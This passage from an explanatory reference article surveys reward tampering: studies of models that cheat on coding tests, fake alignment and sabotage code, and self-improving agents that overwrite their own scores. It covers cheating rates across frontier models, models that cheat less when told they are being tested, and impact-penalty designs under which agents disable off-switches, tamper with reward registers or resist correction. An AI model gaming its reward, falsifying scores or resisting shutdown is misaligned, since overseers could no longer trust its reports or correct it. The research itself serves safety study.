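This is direct wireheading, but the experimenters built the connection to the reward, as Olds and Milner did with their rats. The model only had to write a higher number where it already had to write one. The models were also far smaller than current leading systems. Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

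### Cheating learned in real coding environments

In the self-grading experiment, the models became worse at their task, but the researchers found no wider change in the behaviour they measured. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for such a change using coding environments from the company's actual training process.

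They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in additional training documents or in its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code when it worked as an agent.

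Ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations, made the model behave well in chat. The misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. Three other measures worked better:

- Preventing the model from cheating during training.
- Using a wider variety of situations in safety training.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. One explanation is that a permitted shortcut doesn't teach the model to see itself as breaking rules.

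Some of the cheats made the testing software report success whether or not the program worked. Those reports determined the reward, so the model was tampering with a real reward process, whereas the 2024 experiment had only simulated one. The sabotage and the false show of good intentions resulted from learning to cheat, but they don't raise the model's reward, so they aren't reward tampering.

The researchers had told the model how to cheat, which may have been essential, because a model can't learn a cheat through reinforcement learning if it never tries it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce cheating through reinforcement learning alone, mainly in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The attempt failed, although these are fairly strong coding models for their size.

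More capable models may find cheats more often. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploiting flawed task specifications by between 32 and 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a model that had cheated in 10 percent of cases would cheat in 13 to 27 percent. Models also exploited flaws more often when they reasoned more, though the effect was weak and varied between environments. Common remedies applied after training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The study measured how often models exploited flawed specifications, which they can do without changing the scoring.

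### A model's influence on its own preference data

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The language model therefore writes the examples that its future reward function learns from.

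*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how training on preference labels can reinforce features that nobody asked for. A preference label records which answer is better but not why, so if a model's best answers all share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature too.

They deliberately trained a model to have this flaw. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model was supposed to give a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and otherwise a poor answer that didn't mention it. In practice, it mentioned AI in 42.4 percent of its answers to such prompts and 11.8 percent of its answers to others.

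GPT-4.1 then stood in for the human judges and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. The researchers paired the top answer with the bottom one. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21 percent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 percent. In a survey of human judges, the corresponding figures were 36.05 and 1.31 percent.

GPT-4.1 had no liking for the word itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the word 79.4 percent of the time. The reward model had the opposite tendency and gave the answer with the word a higher reward in 76.9 percent of similar pairs. The average rewards were 5.84 and 5.23. Under the standard formula for these models,

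P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

a difference of 0.61 means that the reward model gives the answer mentioning AI about a 65 percent chance of being preferred.

Training with PPO, or with a method that learns directly from the preferences, raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19.4 to 100 percent on a general set of prompts. Without further training, picking the answer with the highest reward out of 16 raised the share from 20 to 60 percent. The same selection method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands, and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

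By the 2021 definition, corrupting a reward model in this way could count as reward function tampering. But the model forged nothing, and the judges gave their real opinions of the answers. The bias also grew when Hahm and colleagues selected answers using outside reward models that had no preference for the word. This part of the effect is not tampering, because the reward function was sound and selecting for quality also selected for the irrelevant feature.

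When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer similar in quality, the bias no longer grew. The danger therefore depends on a strong link between quality and bias that they had built in themselves. They did not show that an ordinary model has such a link or would create one to protect its aims. They found that existing remedies, such as specialised reward models and repeated rounds of preference training, could not remove the effect without making the answers worse.

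### Agents that rewrite their own evaluation

A self-improving agent can have much more direct access to its own scoring. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools and keeps its records. In each round, the agent proposes changes to the harness, tests the new version, and uses the test score to decide whether to keep it. The score therefore acts as a reward.

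In some systems, the agent can edit the code that computes or records the score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which two lines in an otherwise harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to search published records from four self-improving systems for such edits. They added a fifth system, ScientistOne, whose agents change their workspace but not their own harness.

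| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Part of the process often affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running the agent (42% of findings) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording results (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running the agent (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Each new version inherits its predecessor's code, so one false score can affect many later choices.

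The rates depend on the auditor's accuracy. To measure it, Wang and colleagues had another model plant pairs of edits in real changes. One edit in each pair broke a rule, and the other served a similar purpose legitimately. Luna located 74.9 percent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the legitimate ones. A round can contain many edits. If it had ten legitimate ones and the errors were independent, Luna would wrongly flag at least one about 48 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also checked by hand a sample of Luna's findings on the real records.

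Their definition of tampering is much broader than interference with a reward. It includes missing components, records attributed to the wrong source, and actions outside the agent's permissions. An edit doesn't have to be intentional or help the agent, so a careless programming error could count. The findings about evaluation are the closest to reward function tampering, and they make up about 250 of the 425 findings in HyperAgents. Many of the findings in ADAS concern how the system runs an agent, which needn't affect the score.

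### Cheating rates in late 2026

By mid-2025, cheating was common in tests of leading models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that tests AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. This behaviour included both exploitation and something close to tampering. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they understood that users did not want them.

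A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on computer security tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text without breaking set rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that, over 475 runs per model, cheating rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

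The institute counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating. Some models searched the web for the answer, which leaves the scoring intact, and some got around the limits of their test environment. Others probed the software that ran the test, which is the closest of these to tampering.

The security company Gray Swan has since published much lower rates for some newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), reports further results from the same test.

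| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates are typical of particular developers more than of new models in general. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated more than 20 times as often. The figures also can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since the British tests, because those tests used different tasks and a different definition of cheating.

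Gray Swan's definition is broad too, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The deletion is closer to a harmful side effect than to reward tampering.

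Models that do well on Gray Swan's test still cheat often in other tests. The LessWrong writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of environments that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. Both had a rate of 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test.

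In one of these environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the added line was much more obvious than anything in a normal test. But if a model cheats less when it believes it is being tested, a low rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

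A low rate for a single agent may not hold for groups either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see one another's work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had examples to copy. Some may have taken the wording as permission, as in Hoang's chess test.

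The later results are harder to explain that way. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on new problems with no examples in view, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid defines cheating as passing an automated check without properly doing the task, so these figures concern exploitation of weak checks and don't show how many agents altered a check.

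Few sources count tampering separately. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark that does so for agents that build machine learning systems, and it distinguishes changes to the evaluator from improper access to the test data. A project called Reward Hacking in the Wild collects public complaints about AI agents under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Of its 3,607 reports, 217 are labelled "reward hacking" and 45 "test tampering". Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the labels, so the counts give only a rough idea of how often users notice either behaviour.

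## What an impact penalty does when the reward channel is within reach

Researchers designed impact penalties to prevent side effects, but the penalties might also deter tampering, because an agent that alters its reward changes something in the world. Whether they do depends on how the penalty measures change and on its baseline, the state it compares with the results of the agent's actions.

### Making a powerful AI change little

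An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make such goals safe without having to list everything the AI must not do. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much the impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, at a level the AI can get close to without much difficulty, so that a huge gain on the task can never make up for a huge impact.

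The baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. The signal that starts the AI passes through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, so both outcomes have some probability. The AI compares the future it expects if the signal arrives (event X) with the future it would expect if the signal had failed.

The two futures always differ in detail, because every action moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world using millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all these variables, a possible penalty is

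R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|.

They hope that an AI can't gain much power without shifting some of these probabilities. Unpredictable effects count for little. For example, the AI might make breakfast for a capricious voter who then happens to decide a close election, but it could not have foreseen the result, so its probabilities for the two outcomes hardly differ.

The weight μ is hard to set. Designers could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may also be no value at which the AI is both safe and useful. If people would discuss anything the AI did, and those discussions would influence economic policy or later AI research, every useful action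 has a large impact.

One of their workarounds uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI calculates one coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying the coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

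*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, treats finding a good weight as an open problem even for designers who already have a correct measure of impact.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

Later proposals replaced the billions of variables with a measure of what the agent can still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

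reward − β · d(s, s′).

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β is the weight. In relative reachability, the difference is the average loss of access to all possible states x:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

N is the number of states. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, reach(s, x) is smaller when x takes longer to reach.

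A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states. While both vases are intact, all four states are reachable. After the agent breaks one vase, only two are reachable, so the penalty, which is the fraction of states no longer reachable, is 2/4. After it breaks both, only one is reachable, and the penalty is 3/4.

A simpler penalty equals 1 if the agent can't return to the baseline state, so it is the same for one broken vase as for two. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty and relative reachability in a grid where a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push the box aside or, on a slightly shorter route, into a corner from which nobody could move it. Neither push allowed an exact return to the starting state, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with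 relative reachability pushed it aside because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline causes separate problems. Researchers mainly compare three:

| Baseline | The present state is compared with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Interference: the agent stops changes that others make |
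| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes the results of its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to undo a harmful action it has already paid for |

Krakovna and colleagues used a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person to demonstrate interference. The agent's task was to reach a goal square, and it could take the sushi off the belt on the way without losing any time. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can never be reached again. Agents using relative reachability took the sushi away when the baseline was the starting state. They left it alone with either of the other baselines, since the person would have eaten it anyway.

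In another grid, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation, because without the agent it would have broken. Agents with the discounted penalty saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalizing each action only once, when the agent takes it.

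Penalizing an effect only once has its own drawback. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that includes predicted effects counts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

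Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that offsetting is unsolved. An agent should close a door it opened but should not put a vase it rescued back on the conveyor belt, and no existing baseline distinguishes the two cases. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it keeps earning reward after finishing the task.

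Doing nothing isn't always safe. If the agent is driving a car on a highway, the stepwise baseline, in which the agent does nothing from that step on, leads to a crash.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the idea that designers will often get the reward wrong and want to correct it later. A correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment it would need to pursue the corrected goal. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody can yet specify that goal.

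Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

The scaling term is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals, so only relative changes matter.

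The agent never earns reward for the auxiliary goals. The penalty uses them only to measure how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. They can be random, because many goals depend on the same things. Damage to a machine, for example, makes it harder to produce any of the goods the machine can make.

AUP differs from the original form of relative reachability in its stepwise baseline and in penalising gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grids, using 30 random auxiliary goals in each trial. An agent earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2, on a score it never saw, for causing a particular side effect:

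- **Crate:** pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Person:** bumping into someone who is walking back and forth.
- **Off-switch:** disabling the switch that would shut the agent down.
- **Vase:** saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- **Pallet:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
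| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking only one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

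The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of each grid, while the version that looked one step ahead learned by trial and error. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every level if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains.

### The level with the off-switch

The off-switch level is the published test closest to reward tampering. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it can't reach its goal in that time, so the best result is for it to leave the switch alone and fail at the task. Disabling the switch stops people from correcting the agent, which can count as tampering under the 2021 definition even though the reward doesn't change.

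AUP passes because an agent that is off can achieve nothing, so a shutdown reduces its Q-values for every goal to zero. If the agent would be shut down by default, disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue almost every auxiliary goal, and AUP penalises a rise as much as a fall. The version that penalises only losses does not penalise this rise, so its agent disables the switch.

The one-step version fails for a different reason. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, so the penalty for disabling the switch rather than shutting down should be 250. But the one-step comparison assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal by disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues calculate that the difference is then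 only 1. The full version compares disabling the switch and then waiting with only waiting, which leaves the agent switched off.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same level and also found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if the penalty covered only losses and left it alone if it covered gains too. With the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

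The penalty's effect also depends on how a grid represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues found that penalising gains no longer protected the switch in another grid, where the interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

### Larger worlds

Random goals over every state are impractical in a large world because the agent would take far too long to learn how well it could achieve them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal instead. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.

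"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" tested an impact penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for making or removing certain patterns, and a score hidden from the agent measured how much it disturbed green ones. On the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent trained by PPO without a penalty and caused 39 percent of the side effects. On three simpler tasks, it caused about 28, 63 and 75 percent of the PPO agent's side effects.

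A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, prevented side effects better on two of the simpler tasks, where nothing changed on its own. On the hardest task, it usually left the agent with no reward.

The results were sensitive to the settings. On one task, the reward was 30.9 with a penalty weight of 0.1, 12.1 with a weight of 0.5, and 0 with a weight of 5, which made the agent stop moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one reduced the reward to 0.2.

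*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies AUP to supervising AI systems. But the agent could not alter its own reward in either the five grids or SafeLife.

### A register the agent can alter

This example was invented for this reference and is not a published experiment. A register in the agent's surroundings sets the reward for each step. The agent gets 1 per step for doing its task honestly. If it alters the register, it gets 10 per step, starting with the step on which it makes the change. Altering the register is reward function tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it.

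With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and tampering is worth 100. For simplicity, the example leaves out AUP's scaling term and assumes honest work carries no penalty. AUP then deters tampering only if the weighted penalty exceeds 90.

Suppose first that the auxiliary goals concern only the outside world, such as moving crates or keeping vases intact. The agent can do all of these equally well after altering the register, so every Q-value stays the same and the penalty is zero for any weight λ.

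Turner noticed this property in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that introduced AUP. Turner wrote that the measure gives an agent "no reason to prefer or dis-prefer modification of" its own utility function, because the details of that function don't affect how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary ones. Turner saw this as an advantage because the penalty doesn't make the agent resist correction. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't protect the register when the agent can make the modification itself and gains by it.

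Now add an auxiliary goal that pays 1 for every step on which the register is unaltered. If the agent does nothing, it can collect 10 for this goal. What it can collect after tampering depends on whether it could restore the register:

- **Irreversible tampering.** The agent can never collect anything for this goal again, so the penalty is 10 − 0 = 10. Tampering is worth 100 − 10λ, which is less than 10 when λ exceeds 9.
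- **Tampering it can undo in one step.** The agent misses one payment and could then restore the register, so it can still collect 0.9 × 10 = 9. The penalty is 10 − 9 = 1. Tampering is worth 100 − λ, which is less than 10 when λ exceeds 90.

In both cases, the agent earns the same false reward and has no plan to restore the register. The second penalty is smaller only because the agent could restore the register. AUP measures which options an action opens or closes, not whether the reward is accurate.

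Random auxiliary goals offer some protection if they depend on the register. Suppose the world has ten situations, each with the register altered or unaltered, and each goal assigns each of these 20 states a random reward between 0 and 1. If travel takes no time, the agent can expect about 0.95 per step from the best of the 20 states. Irreversible tampering leaves only ten states within reach, which lowers the expected best reward to about 0.91 per step. The discounted sum of that difference over time is about 0.43, so if the penalty is an average over many such goals, its weight has to exceed about 208 to deter tampering.

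### Paying once for a gain that recurs

With a stepwise baseline, AUP penalizes the agent for tampering only on the step when it alters the register. At the next step, the register stays altered whether the agent does nothing or carries on, so the two actions have the same Q-values. The agent therefore incurs no further penalty but continues to receive 10 per step. The open door works the same way, because the harm becomes part of the baseline once AUP has penalized it.

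The inaction baseline would penalize the agent at every step, since the register would still be intact if the agent had never acted. The total penalty for irreversible tampering is then 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 instead of 10. The table gives the weight AUP needs to deter tampering.

| Auxiliary goals and type of tampering | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Goals ignore the register | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |
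| One goal concerns the register, irreversible tampering | More than 9 | More than 0.9 |
| One goal concerns the register, tampering the agent can undo in one step | More than 90 | More than 9 |

The inaction baseline looks better here, but it also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

The stepwise penalty also discourages an agent from repairing the damage. When the agent can restore the register in one step, doing so raises its ability to pursue the register goal from 9 to 10. AUP penalises this rise by 1, the same as the original tampering. A version that penalised only losses would let the agent restore the register without penalty, but under that version the agent disabled the off-switch.

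A high weight does not solve the problem if honest work also has some impact. Suppose each step of honest work carries a penalty of 0.2. Once λ exceeds 5, honest work is worth less than doing nothing, but irreversible tampering remains worth more than doing nothing until λ reaches 10. The agent therefore tampers at any weight below 10 and does nothing at any weight above it. In this example, a weight that makes the agent work honestly exists only if the penalty for honest work is less than 0.1 per step. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that lowering the weight might take an AI from doing nothing to being dangerous, with no useful behavior in between.

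The required weight also grows with the reward the agent can give itself. If the altered register gave 1,000 per step, the stepwise thresholds would rise from 9 and 90 to 999 and 9,990. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on u would help, because a limit of 1 per step would remove the whole gain from tampering. The agent already gets that much by working honestly. But designers would have to put the limit where the agent can't alter it, which is the same problem they faced with the register.

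### Whose options the penalty protects

Including the register among the auxiliary goals would require designers to know in advance which parts of the reward process the agent might interfere with, but much of AUP's appeal is that it prevents side effects nobody has listed.

Even with a complete list, AUP would measure the wrong thing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. Designers care whether the reward reported to them is accurate and whether they can still correct it. A reversible edit to the register can change these while leaving the agent's options the same.

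Lindner and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a chemical plant, where an AI system controls production and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the penalty measures the amount of waste, not its harm. They conclude that a penalty needs some information about which effects are good or bad, and that this information could also be specified wrongly.

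### When people correct the register

People may also have good reason to change the register. Suppose its initial setting is a mistake, the designers are about to correct it, and one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the register keeps that setting.

A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the correction even though the agent had no part in it. The agent could collect 10 for the auxiliary goal at the start and can collect nothing afterwards, so the penalty is 10 at every step, or 100 in total after discounting. With a weight of 1, the agent would give up as much as 100 units of reward to keep the designers away, ten times the total reward from its honest work. It would protect the faulty setting for the same reason that the agents in the restaurant took the sushi. The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid similarly walked around the user to preserve a wrong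 reward function, but here the motive comes from the penalty.

The full version of AUP discourages this. If the agent does nothing, the designers correct the register and the agent can collect nothing from the auxiliary goal. If it blocks them, it can still collect 10, so blocking carries a penalty of 10. As in the off-switch level, this protection works only if the penalty covers gains and the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the designers' arrival.

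But AUP measures impact against whatever would happen without the agent, legitimate or not. If an intruder were about to corrupt the register, stopping the intruder would carry the same penalty of 10 as blocking the designers.

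## Tampering with the impact penalty itself

In the register example, the agent altered its reward while the penalty still worked as designed. But the agent may also be able to interfere with whatever computes the penalty. Danilo Naiff and Shashwat Goel described this problem in their 2023 review, *Low impact agency*.

### Impact as the agent's model predicts it

A program can calculate the exact effects of an action in a small grid, but an agent in the real world doesn't know exactly how its surroundings will respond, so it has to estimate its impact with its own predictive model. The model supplies both the baseline and the predicted difference from it. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the agent an incentive to change its model until its actions appear to have little impact, whatever their real effects.

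Future penalties may depend even more on the agent's model. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, suggested in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that designers could define impact using features the agent has learned, such as whether a vase is green or red. She also warned that an agent might game its impact measure, and that designers who trusted the measure might have left out other safeguards.

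In this invented example, a robot can raise its score by changing the model used to compute its penalty. The robot can take a shortcut that breaks a vase, for a task reward of 3, or a safe path, for a reward of 1. The penalty for a broken vase is 5, so the shortcut scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the robot takes the safe path. Now suppose the robot can first alter its model so that it no longer registers the vase. If the penalty is computed with the model in place when the robot moves, the shortcut scores 3, although the vase still breaks.

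| Plan | Score by the model in place at the time | Score by the present model |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Take the shortcut | −2 | −2 |
| Alter the model, then take the shortcut | 3 | −2 |

Instead of forgetting the vase, the robot could avoid the penalty by coming to believe that the vase would have fallen anyway, because the penalty covers only differences from the baseline. Under AUP, it could also come to believe that none of the auxiliary goals depends on the vase.

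### Whether this incentive is stronger than ordinary reward tampering

Naiff and Goel think the incentive to tamper with the model is even greater than the incentive to tamper with reward, because changing the model helps the agent achieve goals in the real world, and not only get a better signal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to cross the room has no use for a falsified reward, but it would benefit from escaping a penalty that keeps it off the shortcut.

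This reasoning applies to an agent that cares about its task and treats the penalty as an outside constraint, but not to one that maximizes reward minus penalty, as the designs in the previous section do. The latter values avoiding one unit of penalty exactly as much as gaining one unit of reward, so it has no general reason to prefer one kind of tampering to the other.

The possible gain can also be much smaller than from tampering with the reward. These penalties can't fall below zero, so the most an agent can gain by falsifying one is the difference between the score of its best plan without the penalty and the score of its best plan with it. For the robot, that is 3 − 1 = 2. The agent with the register could raise its reward from 1 to 10 at every step, or to 1,000 if the register allowed it.

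A false model can also spoil the agent's plans, just as pictures taped over a shared camera hide the way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that achieves goals requiring many steps must have learned a highly accurate model, even if the agent often fails. Suppose altering the model gives the robot a probability q of getting lost on the shortcut and earning nothing. The plan is then worth 3(1 − q), which is still more than the safe path if q is less than two-thirds.

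The theorem also allows gaps in an agent's model, since the agent need not learn every unlikely event. By definition, the task doesn't require a side effect, so hiding one may barely affect the agent's performance. The robot needs to know where the walls are, but it may not need to know what happens to the vase after it has passed. Naiff and Goel's claim is therefore most plausible for an agent that cares about its task and can falsify a part of its model that the task doesn't use. They offer no calculation or experiment to support it as a general rule.

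### Judging impact by the present model

The remedy for belief-based rewards, having the agent evaluate the future with its current model, also works for the robot. That model still includes the vase and predicts that the shortcut will break it, so the plan scores −2 again even if it includes altering the model first. The robot therefore takes the safe path.

Extending the remedy to impact penalties is an inference, because Everitt and colleagues made their argument about rewards. It would need at least these assumptions:

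- The agent can't change the rest of the penalty, including its weight, its auxiliary goals and the rule for choosing a baseline.
- The agent's model affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- The present model predicts the damage, and the penalty function interprets that prediction correctly.
- The same model supplies both the baseline and the predicted result of the action.

The last assumption matters because two models can represent the same belief differently. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, 90 percent confidence in the first of two states is (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in another. A penalty that compared a baseline from the first model with a prediction from the second could be large even if nothing in the world had changed.

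Even under these assumptions, an agent that plans for later changes to its model may resist correction, as it may with belief-based rewards. Suppose the robot's model omits the vase by mistake, so the robot values the shortcut at 3. It expects that if the designers correct the model, it will take the safe path, which it now values at 1. It would therefore give up as much as 2 units of reward to avoid the correction.

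### When the model changes through learning

An agent's measure of impact can also go wrong without tampering. As the agent learns, it may start to describe the world in different terms, and what it counts as impact may no longer match what people mean by it. Naiff and Goel compare this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer considers private blasphemy serious.

Lindner and colleagues noticed part of this problem in 2021. An advanced system might predict the consequences of its actions better if it changed the features it uses to describe the world, but its designers would then no longer control how detailed those features are. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables depend on that control.

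Judging each plan by the present model doesn't solve this, because learning changes the present model too. Freezing the model would prevent both drift and tampering, but it would also prevent the agent from learning that its actions cause harm it hadn't known about.

Naiff and Goel wrote in March 2023 that, to their knowledge, the literature on low impact was lacking on how measured impact should respond as the agent's model improves, and on how to stop the agent from changing its model to make its impact look smaller. They consider these problems as important as choosing a baseline and a measure of impact. The survey by Lindner and colleagues covers the baseline, the measure and the weight in detail, but doesn't discuss tampering.

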